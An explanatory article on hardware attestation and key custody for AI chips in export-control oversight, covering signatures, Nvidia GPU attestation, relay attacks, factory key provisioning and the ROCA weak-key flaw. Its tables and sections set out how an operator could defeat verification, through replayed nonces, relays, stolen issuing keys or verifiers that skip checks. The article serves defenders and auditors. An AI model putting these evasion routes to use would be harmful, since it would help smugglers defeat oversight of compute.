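# Key Custody and Verification in Hardware Attestation for AI Chips

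## What hardware attestation is and why compute oversight uses it

Hardware attestation lets a device prove facts about itself to a remote party, who need not trust the people in charge of the device. The device holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement, called an attestation, about, for example, which device it is or which software it has loaded. The device's maker supplies a certificate for the key, so anyone who trusts the maker can check the statement. The technique is already common in commerce. Google uses a form of it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many video games use one to combat cheating, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Proponents of compute oversight, the effort to keep track of the chips that train and run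 AI models, want to use it too.

An export official who needs to confirm that a chip in a foreign data centre is genuine, and is the same chip her government licensed, must rely mostly on a serial number. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers full of restricted Nvidia chips to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, many of which went on to China in unmarked boxes, and that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas in their place. It also alleges that before a Commerce Department inspection, Ting-Wei Sun and a broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Sun has since pleaded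 guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges against the other two defendants remain allegations. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and the third defendant is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

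Reading the serial number electronically instead of off a sticker doesn't help much. TelecomLive's *US asks Nvidia to probe how its chips ended up in China* relays a press report that smugglers have in some cases also altered serial numbers in the servers' operating system. The official has to see a serial number to check it, and anyone who has seen it can put it on something else. She needs a test that only the real chip can pass, even if a counterfeiter has watched every previous inspection.

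### The cryptography, from the bottom up

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash (256 bits for the common function SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash, so a hash serves as a fingerprint. Engineers call the hash of a chip's code or settings a measurement. A measurement identifies code but doesn't show whether the code is any good. For this reason, *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the trusted platform module, ties the value of a software hash to an audit of the software.

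Next come the keys. A private key and a public key are two linked numbers, and the link is short enough to show. In OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, the specification for an open-source security chip, the private key is a random whole number d. The public key is Q = d·G, where G is a fixed, published point on an elliptic curve (a set of points with a rule for adding any two to get a third) and d·G means adding d copies of G together. Getting from d to Q takes a computer a moment. Getting back from Q to d is hopeless with any method now known on ordinary computers, though a large quantum computer would change that. (The example is closer to AI chips than it may look: Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a proposal for a tamper-proof processor that would police an AI chip, whose designers recommend OpenTitan or something similar as its basis.)

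Only the holder of d can produce a signature for a given message, and anyone with Q can check it. OpenTitan uses the ECDSA signature scheme. To sign, the device hashes the message to a number h, picks a fresh random number k, and computes r, the horizontal coordinate of the point k·G, and s = (h + r·d)/k. (All the arithmetic is modulo n, the number of points that G generates.) The signature is the pair r and s. The checker computes the point (h/s)·G + (r/s)·Q and tests whether its horizontal coordinate equals r. For an honest signature it does, because Q is d·G, so the sum is ((h + r·d)/s)·G, which equals k·G. The checker needs only the message, the signature and public values, not d, so it can't sign anything in the chip's name.

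Anyone who learns the one-time number k for a single signature can use the same formula to compute the private key, d = (s·k − h)/r. The key can therefore leak without anyone copying it out of the chip.

So far the official can establish that whatever answered her holds the private key matching Q. She has no reason yet to think that Q belongs to a real chip, because a smuggler can generate a key pair on a laptop. She needs a certificate to show that, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device. The signer is a certificate authority, an organisation (here usually the chip's maker or a department of it) that others have agreed to trust on such matters. In OpenTitan's format, the certificate contains the chip's public key, a device identifier, hashes of the first two pieces of code that run at start-up, an expiry date of 31 December 9999, and a field that shows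 whether the chip is in normal or debugging mode.

The certificate authority signs with its own key, so the official needs a reason to trust that key too, usually a certificate from a higher authority. This chain ends at a root key, whose public half she obtained in advance by a route she trusts. OpenTitan also allows a maker to replace the chain with a registry of genuine public keys, in which case the official has to trust whoever decides what goes into the registry.

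The certificate shows the export official that the chip is genuine, but not that it is the licensed chip. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a similar problem with office laptops. A company that checks laptops before they join its network wants to admit only the healthy machines it owns, not every healthy machine from the same manufacturer, so it needs a list of particular devices. The official likewise needs a record that ties each licence to particular public keys, which cryptography on the chip cannot provide.

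### Who does what

The laptop example comes from RFC 9334, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2023 and which supplies the usual vocabulary for remote attestation. (People call it a standard. Strictly it is an informational document.) It defines roles by what each one produces and consumes, and the main five map onto chip oversight like this:

| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | Party in chip oversight |
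|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed statements about itself | The AI chip |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester, typically with a certificate | The chip's maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements of approved code | The maker again |
| Verifier | Checks the statements against certificates, reference values and a policy | An auditor |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The government, for instance its export agency |

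The chip's signed statement goes to the auditor, who checks it and reports to the government, which then decides whether to renew a licence. The Trusted Computing Group points out that a verifier that only logs attestations where nobody looks has no effect on security.

These roles could be assigned differently. Birkholz and colleagues let one party hold several roles, so the government could be its own verifier. The maker could also run the verifier, but then the government would be relying on the maker's word about the chip, the approved code and the check itself. The verifier's independence is a practical concern, since the Super Micro indictment alleges that one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

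The type of key the auditor holds also matters. An auditor can check signatures with only public keys. Birkholz and colleagues also allow the verifier to keep a guarded list of symmetric keys, each of which can both make and check a proof. An auditor with such a list could forge the proofs it was supposed to examine.

The table has no separate line for the operator, the company that runs the data centre and has the chip in its possession, although the operator is the party of most concern in compute oversight. In ordinary commercial use the operator often wants the check to work, but in export control it may be the smuggler. CNAS warns that commercial mechanisms of this kind generally aren't designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, which an operator has. If the maker and the operator are different companies, a fraud would need both, but the Trusted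 Computing Group notes that cloud providers increasingly make their own silicon. For those chips, the company that vouches for the hardware is also the company under inspection.

### Key custody

Everything above depends on secrets, so for any scheme it matters who has them. For oversight, key custody includes not only who holds a secret key, but also who holds anything from which someone could recompute it and who can order the key's use.

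OpenTitan allows two ways of giving a chip its secrets at the factory. The chip can generate them internally, in which case they never leave it, or a provisioning appliance can generate and inject them, which is faster. With injection, a machine outside the chip holds the secrets at least briefly, so an account of custody has to include that machine and the people who run it, even if they promise to delete the secrets.

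Recomputation is easier to miss. In OpenTitan's main scheme, the chip doesn't store its private key, d. It recomputes the same d each time it needs it, by running a fixed calculation on root secrets from the factory and a stored random seed. Anyone else with the same inputs could do the same. A maker could therefore truthfully declare that it keeps no copy of any private key while keeping a file from which it could regenerate them all.

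Custody also includes the power to order the key's use. In OpenTitan, the owner's operating system can queue a request for a new certificate and restart the chip. Early start-up code signed by the maker then derives the private key, signs the certificate and wipes the key from memory before later software runs. The owner can trigger a signature but can't read the key or choose freely what it signs. Under a looser arrangement, a company might keep a key in a sealed module that signs whatever an authorised employee submits, so a thief who can get signatures this way has little need of the key itself. The employee, the manager who gives the employee orders, and arguably the government that can compel the manager then share custody.

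The keys fall into three families, and the damage from losing a key depends on its family. A device key is the private key inside one chip. Whoever gets it can impersonate that chip, so a dummy server could answer the official's challenge correctly, but only under that chip's identity.

An issuing key is the private key a certificate authority uses to sign certificates. A smuggler with a stolen issuing key can generate any number of key pairs on the laptop mentioned above and certify each as belonging to a genuine chip, without using a real chip. Checking against a separate list of licensed public keys would still expose the fake keys, provided the smuggler can't add to the list.

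A chip uses a firmware-signing key to check which low-level code it may run. Someone who steals the signing key can get malicious code accepted as the maker's own, even on a real chip with a valid certificate and a device key that has never leaked. That code may then be able to use a genuine key to sign false statements. The severity depends on the chip's design. In OpenTitan, a field update to the maker-signed start-up code may invalidate the device key and its certificate, which would leave the malicious firmware with an uncertified key. A chip whose key stays the same whatever code it runs lacks this protection.

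### What oversight would ask of a chip

According to CNAS, exporters and Commerce Department officials have no reliable way to know who possesses AI chips after export or how the holders use them. Ansari also finds that export controls assume more than anyone can verify, and adds that the compute thresholds in AI regulation rest on figures that developers report themselves. An official might want a chip to supply four kinds of information: its identity (the basic one), its location, its state (which firmware and settings it runs), and its workload (such as how much computation it has done). Methods for supplying some of these are much more mature than others. CNAS thinks country-level location checks can be implemented immediately, while Ansari thinks on-chip metering of computation still needs research and estimates that it will take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years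 to deploy widely.

Identity comes first because the others depend on it. A timing measurement that places a chip in Singapore doesn't help if the official can't tell *which* chip replied, and a software report that shows no problems might come from a clean machine that the operator keeps for inspections.

Identity alone isn't enough for her either. A dummy with no chip inside would fail a challenge, so a challenge would have exposed the warehouse in the Super Micro case, provided she treated silence as failure. But a dummy with a network connection could relay her challenge to the real chip in China and return a valid signature. CNAS describes a smuggler who had 2,400 AI chips installed in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Those chips were real and would have passed every identity check on the day of the visit, so catching that scheme takes repeated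 checks and some evidence of location.

Each step of the practical work depends on earlier ones. A chip has to prove that it holds its private key, and that proof is only as trustworthy as the process used to create and certify the key. An auditor then has to check the proof, preferably without gaining the ability to forge it, and somebody has to store any secrets kept outside the chip. Keys will leak, so the parties need a way to recover. An export agency, or two states with little reason to trust each other, can use the result only after these steps are in place.

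## How a chip proves that it holds its private key

The export official can't ask to see a chip's private key, because anyone who has seen the key can use it. Instead, she can send the chip an unpredictable number and ask for an answer that only the holder of the key could calculate. Engineers call this challenge and response. OpenTitan's ECDSA signatures work for this, but the arithmetic is easier to follow in a simpler, related scheme that the mathematician Claus Schnorr published in 1989 for smart cards.

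### A worked example with small numbers

All multiplication here is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat. The length of this cycle, 11, is called the order of 2, and exponents that differ by 11 give the same result.

The chip's private key is 7. Its public key is 2^7, which is 13, and the official has that number from the chip's certificate. The exchange goes like this:

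1. The chip picks a random number, 5, keeps it secret and sends 2^5 = 9.
2. The official picks a random challenge, 3, and sends it.
3. The chip multiplies the challenge by its private key, adds its secret random number and sends the remainder modulo 11. Here 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, so it sends 4.
4. The official calculates 2^4 = 16, and separately 9 × 13^3 = 16. The two agree, so she accepts.

The two results agree for any honest answer because 2^(5 + 3 × 7) equals 2^5 × (2^7)^3. The verifier already has 2^5 (the 9) and 2^7 (the 13), so she can check the answer without using a secret.

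This should convince her because anyone who can answer more than one challenge after sending 9 has enough information to work out the private key. For a challenge of 3, the answer is 4. For a challenge of 4, it is 5 + 28 = 33, which is 0 modulo 11. Subtracting the first answer from the second cancels the secret 5 and leaves −4, which is 7 modulo 11, the private key.

An impostor without the key can therefore prepare for at most one challenge, which he has to guess. If he guesses 3, he chooses his answer first, say 6, and works backwards to an opening number that fits it, in this case 13 (2^6 and 13 × 13^3 both come to 18). He sends 13, and if the official replies with 3, he passes. His chance is 1 in 11 here and practically zero with numbers of realistic size. The test works only because he must commit to the opening number before he sees the challenge. If the official announced her challenge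 first, any impostor could work backwards from it and pass.

If the chip ever mistakenly uses the same secret 5 for two different challenges, anyone listening can recover the key by doing the subtraction above.

The impostor or the official could write down a record that passes the check, such as (13, 3, 6), without talking to anyone. The record of a Schnorr exchange therefore convinces only the person who drew the challenge, which is a problem if she needs to show it to a court or another government. Signatures solve this by having the chip hash its opening number together with the message and use the result as the challenge. An impostor can no longer fix the challenge first and then find an opening number to fit it, because every new opening number gives a new hash. The message includes the official's random number, and anyone with the public key can check the signature years later, though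 they would have to take her word for when she drew that number.

### Why real keys are so long

A smuggler who knows that the public key is 13 can find the private key by listing powers of 2 until 13 appears. It is the seventh, so the private key is 7. Cleverer methods need only about as many steps as the square root of the length of the list. For a list whose length is a 384-bit number, that is about 2^192, or 6 × 10^57, steps, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about 2 × 10^32 years. Keys of 256 bits would already take that machine about ten trillion years, so the extra bits are a margin against better methods that somebody may yet find.

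Nvidia appears to use the larger size. An IETF wiki page reproduces one of its certificates, which carries an ECDSA signature made of two 384-bit numbers. Judging by its web addresses, the certificate belongs to a networking product, so it is only indirect evidence about GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation.

The necessary key length also depends on the kind of mathematics. Multiplication modulo a prime, as in the example, gives attackers extra shortcuts, so a secure version would need a modulus of thousands of bits. Elliptic curves have no known shortcut of this kind, so 384 bits are enough. Nvidia's firmware signatures use RSA, an older scheme that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes keys of about 3,000 bits for these signatures.

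### Unforgeability and the nonce

Cryptographers hold signature schemes to a standard called unforgeability. The standard assumes an attacker who knows the public key and can get the device to sign as many messages of his choice as he likes. He wins if he can then produce a valid signature on even one message that the device has not signed. A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. Nobody has proved outright that Schnorr signatures or ECDSA meet this standard. Cryptographers believe they do because, in decades, nobody has found a fast way to compute the private key from the public one.

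The operator of a data centre has all of the attacker's powers. He has the chip in his building and can send it challenges all day, so he could collect millions of genuine signed answers before an inspection. Unforgeability means that none of them helps him forge the chip's signature on a number it hasn't signed yet.

The proof then depends on the official's number, called a nonce, being new. Nvidia's nonces are 32 bytes (256 bits) long, which allows about 10^77 different values. If officials send a trillion challenges, the chance that any nonce repeats is about 4 in 10^54. With a 4-byte nonce, officials would probably repeat one within about 77,000 challenges, and a patient operator could collect an answer for each of the 4.3 billion possible values.

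These odds assume that nobody can predict or choose the nonce, so it matters who generates it. In Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, the customer generates the 32 random bytes on the virtual machine whose GPU is being tested. The tool in Nvidia's *Quick Start Guide* generates a nonce if the user doesn't supply one, and Intel's software (2026) does the same for a check of the GPU alone, on the machine that collects the evidence. These arrangements suit a customer checking hardware he has rented. In an inspection, they would let the operator choose the nonce, and he could pick one for which he already had a signed report. The official therefore has to supply the nonce herself and check that the signed report contains it.

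### A real check on an Nvidia GPU

Nvidia built its attestation for confidential computing, which is meant to keep a customer's data secret from the company that owns the GPU the customer rents. The H100, a GPU of Nvidia's Hopper generation, needs a confidential virtual machine to do this. This is an isolated virtual computer running on the host computer. The host's main processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the host's administrators can't read it.

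Nvidia publishes few technical details about this process, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They modified the open parts of Nvidia's driver, ran it with an H100, and intercepted the reports and certificates that came back.

The driver and the GPU communicate using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a protocol that lets a host request a device's certificates and signed measurements and set up an encrypted session with it. The driver, inside the virtual machine, makes the requests, and a program on the GPU responds. The two first negotiate a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys to protect their later traffic. Nvidia describes the messages more explicitly for its BlueField-3 network processor. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*,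 BlueField-3 answers a GET_CERTIFICATE request with its complete certificate chain, and signs its measurements with the private key that belongs to the last certificate in the chain.

On the GPU, the check starts with the nonce, which reaches the chip through the driver. The GPU returns a report of 64 records, each with a hash of some piece of firmware or configuration, along with data that identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS (the firmware that starts the card). It signs the report with an attestation key, which is separate from the device key. To make the attestation key, the GPU mixes a secret in its fuses with measurements of its firmware, and it then uses the device key to sign a certificate for the result. Different firmware therefore gives a different attestation key. (How the fused secret got there is a matter for the factory.)

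The verifier now has to connect the attestation key to Nvidia through a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for the attestation key and the device key. The driver supplies the other three, for the authority that certified the device, for the GPU model and for the root. The verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy, because otherwise a tampered driver could supply an entirely forged chain in which every signature was valid.

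Gu and colleagues describe a verifier that validates the certificate chain before it fetches the report, but a developer's outline in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* puts the report first. The order makes no difference as long as both checks have to pass.

The verifier next asks an Nvidia service whether each certificate in the chain has been revoked, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). This check matters because a device's certificate never expires in practice. In a sample result that Intel published in June 2026 for two GPUs of the newer Blackwell generation, the chips' certificate chains run to the end of 9999, as OpenTitan's certificates do, while the certificates behind the reference values expire in 2027. If a device's key leaks, the verifier will keep accepting its certificate until a query shows that it has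 been revoked. The operator may control the network that carries the query and could try to replay an old "good" reply, so the verifier puts a second nonce in the query. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* has a separate field to show whether the reply matched that nonce.

The verifier then uses the version numbers in the report to download two files of reference values, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. Each file has its own signature and certificate chain, which the verifier checks against another root certificate that it stores locally. It then compares each measurement with the allowed values in the files. If any measurement doesn't match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

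If everything matches, the verifier reports success, and the customer can set the GPU to "ready" and start sending it work. An export agency would instead decide whether to accept the chip as present and in order. A failure is harder to interpret because it often has an innocent cause. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells a user who sees a mismatched nonce to try again, with the same driver or a different one, and to report the problem if it persists. According to Nvidia, missing reference values may just mean that confidential computing doesn't support the installed driver version. A customer can reasonably retry until the check passes, but an official who does so without recording the first failure lets a cheater keep trying without being noticed.

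### What happens when a verifier skips a step

Each check stops a particular fraud:

| Skipped check | What the verifier then accepts | What the check would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce in the report | A recording of an old, genuine answer | Nonce mismatch |
| Signature on the report | Measurements that the operator typed in himself | Invalid signature |
| Certificate chain up to the verifier's own root | A key pair from a laptop, with home-made certificates | Failed chain validation |
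| Revocation query | A leaked key that Nvidia has withdrawn | Status "revoked" |
| Nonce in the revocation reply | A "good" reply from before the withdrawal | Second nonce mismatch |
| Signature on the reference values | A list rewritten to approve tampered firmware | Reference file with an invalid signature |
| Comparison of measurements | A genuine chip with firmware that nobody approved | Mismatched measurement |

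Nvidia lists distinct error codes in its software for several failed checks, including a mismatched nonce, an invalid signature and a bad revocation status. But a verifier that skips a check raises no error, so its reports look like those of a careful verifier even when it misses a fraud.

An agency can test its auditor's software by deliberately giving it bad evidence. This is easy because the tool in the *Quick Start Guide* can read a GPU's evidence from a file instead of from a live chip. The agency could give the auditor yesterday's file with today's nonce, or a report with one altered digit, and see whether the software rejects it.

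### Which part of the chip signs

Public documents differ on which part of the GPU makes the signature. The H100 contains several small processors besides its compute cores. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks other processors' firmware. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the chip and answers SPDM requests, and SEC2 handles encrypted data and commands. Gu and colleagues conclude, mainly from Nvidia's patents, that SEC2 produces the report and alone has access to the device key. They also mention a talk in which Nvidia engineers assign attestation to the FSP. In the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, an Nvidia engineer writes that one partition of the GSP handles the SPDM messages and another signs them.

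Gu and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter for security whether the FSP or SEC2 does the signing, because the customer has to trust both anyway. That's reasonable for a customer, but an auditor whose opponent owns the machine has more reason to care which code could misuse the key. The GSP's firmware usually ships with the driver and does much besides attestation. If it does the signing, a flaw in it might let an attacker obtain false signatures even though he could never read the key. Because the firmware is closed, outsiders can't determine which component signs.

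SEC2's role at start-up is also unclear on Blackwell. The Linux kernel documentation describes the same start-up sequence for Hopper and Blackwell, in which the FSP leads and SEC2 has no part. Gu and colleagues found signs in Nvidia's driver that SEC2 can also start the GSP on Blackwell. Both could be true, because the documentation covers only one driver and warns that its contents may change.

### Blackwell and Vera Rubin

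The check follows the same logic on newer hardware but has to cover more parts at once. Intel's service accepts evidence from up to eight Blackwell or Hopper GPUs in one request and returns a verdict for the whole batch and a result for each GPU. In Intel's sample, the two GPUs signed the same nonce and have different identifiers. An inspector counting chips should check those identifiers as well as the overall verdict, because the signature arithmetic does not prevent one chip from signing the same nonce eight times.

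The links between GPUs have changed more. AI companies join many GPUs with a fast connection called NVLink. On Hopper, Nvidia's multi-GPU mode encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the main processor but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed, according to Gu and colleagues. Someone with access to the links could read or alter what passes between two chips even if both had passed attestation. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic too, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes, and a remote party checks a signed statement from an Intel processor together with the GPU's report.

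Vera Rubin NVL72, the generation after Blackwell, has 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in one rack. Nvidia says that its confidential computing now covers the whole rack, and VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every connection inside it. Attesting such a rack is harder than attesting its parts. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, say that one challenge they have run into is "binding" separate components into one trusted system so that nobody can relay or substitute answers. A set of 108 valid signatures would show that 108 genuine parts exist and are switched on, but not that they are in the same rack.

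### What a valid answer proves

If all the checks pass, the official knows that someone able to use a certified private key signed her nonce after she sent it. She also knows that Nvidia had not revoked the certificate when she asked, and that the measurements match approved firmware. If nobody has extracted the key or subverted the firmware, a genuine GPU signed the nonce. She can compare the GPU's identifier with the licence to see whether it is one she is looking for.

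Nvidia claims that attestation proves a GPU is genuine and running authentic firmware. This is about right, except that Nvidia's security design doesn't try to cover attackers who open the chip package to probe it, as Gu and colleagues note. An operator with a warehouse of GPUs can afford to ruin a few this way. Nvidia also says attestation confirms that systems are "operating as intended", which goes too far for oversight because overseers need to know who intended what.

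The report doesn't show what the GPU is computing. Its measurements cover firmware, driver and settings, so they would be the same for a weather forecast and for the training of a large AI model. Adding the main processor's signed statement helps somewhat, because it includes a measurement of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. But if that software was a general-purpose operating system, the operator could have run anything on it since.

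A valid answer also applies only to the time of the check. The *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026), a draft format for combined results from Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, assumes that the set of trusted components doesn't change afterward. Plugging in another GPU while the system is running breaks that assumption, so the draft requires someone to block it. An operator who wanted to swap hardware after an inspection would probably not block it.

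### Tying the answer to a particular machine

The evidence also doesn't include the chip's location, so a dummy server that forwards the official's nonce to a real chip abroad would still pass every check above. Security engineers call this a relay attack, and it works because the evidence is data that can be sent from one machine to another. Intel's documentation allows for a GPU in a remote server, as long as the driver runs on that server, and the *Quick Start Guide* tool accepts evidence from a file, wherever the file came from. The nonce rules out an old file, but a network connection can deliver a new one in a fraction of a second.

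Confidential computing can tolerate a relay of this kind. The customer wants to send secret data to a genuine GPU and encrypts it with keys that only the attested system has. The draft profile for combined results supports this with a temporary key for delivering secrets. If someone in the middle forwards the messages, the data still ends up in a genuine GPU. But an official inspecting chips has no secret to deliver. She wants to know about one particular box, and a relay can deceive her by passing off another machine's attestation as that box's, so a mechanism that is sound for Nvidia's customers may not protect her.

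Relays can also harm ordinary users when a proof has two parts. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that a verifier may accept a genuine hardware report alongside an organisation's certificate without detecting that the two come from different machines. Researchers have therefore worked on binding, which means designing an answer so that it fails verification if it comes from the wrong machine.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) uses a hardware-dependent key to check that evidence comes from the machine that received the verifier's request. One protected program receives the request, and another helps collect the evidence. Each derives a secret key from the machine it runs on, and two programs on the same machine derive the same key under the same conditions. The helper encrypts the nonce with its key, and the first program tries to decrypt it. If an attacker has sent the request for evidence to a different machine,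 the keys differ and decryption fails. The check wouldn't catch an operator who forwards the verifier's entire conversation to a distant machine, because both programs would then be running there and their keys would match.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) goes further by binding the answer to a known data centre. It ties the virtual machine's attestation to a record of how the underlying host started up, which the cloud provider vouches for, and cross-checks measurements between the two. An answer from a machine outside the provider's fleet then fails the check. The paper reports that the design defeats all six software-only attacks it considers. But the scheme relies on the provider to identify its own machines, and the provider may be the suspect in an export investigation.

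An official on site can check for a relay more crudely by plugging her own equipment into the server, disconnecting everything else, and then sending the nonce. A relay needs a path to the outside, so if she has cut every path, the answer must come from something in the room. She would have to be sure that she had found every cable and radio. An official working remotely can't cut these connections, so she has to look for evidence in how quickly the answer comes back.

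## Creating the device key and certifying it at the factory

When the export official checks a signature, she relies on work done in a factory months or years earlier, where the chip received its private key and somebody signed a certificate for it. If a technician kept a copy of the key, he can now sign her nonce on a laptop and pass every check described so far.

Chips can get their keys in several ways. *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2025), a working draft from the Internet Research Task Force, names these methods after vegetables. In the avocado method, for example, the device generates its own key. The draft does not rank the methods numerically because too much depends on the people involved. An auditor can still ask who could have had a copy of the key on the first day and how anyone would know.

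### Keys made outside the chip

The simplest method is injection. Factory equipment generates a key pair, gets a certificate for it and writes both into the chip. The private key often goes into fuses, which are tiny switches that can't be reset once set.

Generating device keys outside the chip lets a factory prepare keys and certificates in advance, so the assembly line keeps moving when the connection to the certificate authority fails. The factory can also load firmware, key and certificate in a single step. Key quality is easier to check because one well-tested machine generates all the keys, instead of a small circuit in each chip.

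The drawback is that the equipment has access to every key, and the people who run it might too. Richardson notes that this makes the factory a more valuable target. A factory can shorten the time each key is exposed by installing the key immediately and never storing it, but the factory then loses most of the benefit of preparing keys in advance.

The key also has to get from the equipment to the chip, and Richardson points out that a blank device has no key to protect the delivery. In OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, the chip therefore starts by generating a temporary key pair and sending out the public half. A provisioning appliance, which is a locked-down server on the factory floor, then encrypts the permanent secrets so that only that chip can read them. The test machine between them handles only encrypted data. OpenTitan uses this method because it doesn't trust the foundry that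 makes the wafers, or the contractor that packages and tests the chips, to keep a secret. It does trust the appliance and the attached hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant box that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. Because the appliance has held the secrets as well as the chip, anyone who could alter the appliance's software could also have obtained them.

In a variation on injection, the chip supplier burns a random secret seed, typically at least 256 bits long, into each chip and sends a list of the seeds, often by courier, to the company that builds the finished device. The chip and the device company each derive the same key pair from the seed. The company certifies the public key and should destroy the private key. The assembly plant never handles a key, but the chip supplier and the device company have both had the means to compute every private key.

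An auditor can visit the factory and ask for the appliance's software and logs, a list of the people with access, and the procedure for deleting secrets. But she can't get proof that no copy of the secrets exists, because copying a file doesn't change the original.

### Keys made on the chip

If the chip generates its own key from electrical noise and releases only the public half, nobody else initially has a copy of the private half. This slows production, because the certificate can't be issued until the key exists, and the line may have to wait for the certificate authority. Afterwards, the chip must set a permanent flag so that nobody can make it generate a new key or accept a new certificate as though it were still in the factory.

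However, the arrangement now depends on a generator inside a sealed chip. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) found that security chips from Infineon, a large supplier, had been producing weak RSA keys since at least 2012, although the chips had passed two widely used security certifications. An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can find the primes has the private key. The fault lay in a software library that turned random numbers into primes, not in the chips' random number generators.

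The library built every prime in the form k·M + (65537^a mod M), where M is the product of many small primes (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and only k and a are random. An attacker who guesses a knows the prime's remainder when divided by M. A method devised by the mathematician Don Coppersmith can then recover the whole prime. The researchers shrank M to keep the number of guesses manageable. They estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost $40 to $80 in rented computing, and a 2,048-bit key $20,000 to $40,000.

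The weak keys were easy to recognise from their public halves alone. Dividing 65537 by 11 leaves 10, and every power of 10 leaves either 10 or 1 when divided by 11. Each weak prime therefore leaves 10 or 1, and so does their product N. A sound N leaves each remainder from 1 to 10 equally often, so it matches the weak pattern by chance one time in five. With 37 in place of 11, a weak key can leave only 1, 10 or 26, while a sound key can leave any of 36 remainders and matches one time in twelve. A sound key matches both patterns one time in 60, and testing a few more small primes makes a false alarm very unlikely.

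Nemec and colleagues confirmed about 760,000 weak keys and thought the true number might be a hundred or a thousand times higher. Estonia had put the chips in its national identity cards. It blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and issued new certificates, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017).

Nvidia's ECDSA device keys would not have this flaw, because an elliptic-curve private key is just a random number, with no primes to build. The researchers also found nothing wrong with the elliptic-curve keys that the same library made. But a random number generator can be faulty. Nemec and colleagues mention that in 2013 other researchers broke keys from Taiwanese citizen cards because a manufacturing defect had spoiled the random number generator in some cards. An auditor who had tested a few good cards would have missed the defect.

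The auditor would do better to ask for the public key of every chip in a product line. The ROCA team used a similar method, studying the statistics of a large number of keys without taking a chip apart. Public keys are safe to hand over, so a maker has little excuse to refuse. But checking them for duplicates would miss some faulty generators. If a generator could produce only 500 billion different keys, the auditor would probably find two chips with the same key among a million. If it could produce a billion billion, she would almost certainly find no duplicates, even though the imaginary machine from the previous section could try every possible key in about a second.

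A dishonest maker could go further and seed every generator with a secret that it keeps. The public keys would then pass any statistical test, and the maker could recompute all the private keys. To rule this out, the auditor would need the generator's design, raw output from chips she picked herself, and some assurance that the factory followed the design. On-chip generation therefore removes the copies that injection creates, but it makes the key's quality much harder to check. One remedy Nemec and colleagues suggested for the Infineon chips was to generate the key outside the chip and import it.

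### Keys recomputed at every start

A chip can also recompute its keys from a stored secret, as OpenTitan's does. The usual way of doing this is DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, a method from the Trusted Computing Group. A good example is Caliptra, an open-source security block that chip designers can build into data-centre processors. AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to its specification, in which CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists Google, Microsoft and AMD as committed to using it in chips of their own. At each cold start, a Caliptra chip goes through these steps:

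1. The hardware reads an encrypted 512-bit seed from fuses and decrypts it with a key built into the circuit. The result is the unique device secret.
2. From this secret the chip derives its IDevID (initial device identity) key, which never changes. The hardware then erases the secret.
3. The chip mixes in "field entropy", up to 32 bytes that the owner can burn into fuses after buying the chip, and derives its LDevID (local device identity) key. It signs a certificate for this key with the IDevID key.
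4. It mixes in a hash of the first firmware to run, together with whether debugging is switched on, and derives another key. The LDevID key signs the certificate for that one.
5. The first firmware does the same for the main firmware.

The mixing in the last two steps uses HMAC, a hash function that takes a secret key as well as a message. Each stage computes new secret = HMAC(old secret, measurement) and passes on only the new secret. HMAC can't be run backwards, so an attacker who takes over the main firmware gets that stage's keys but can't work out the earlier ones. Different firmware also gives different keys, as on Nvidia's H100.

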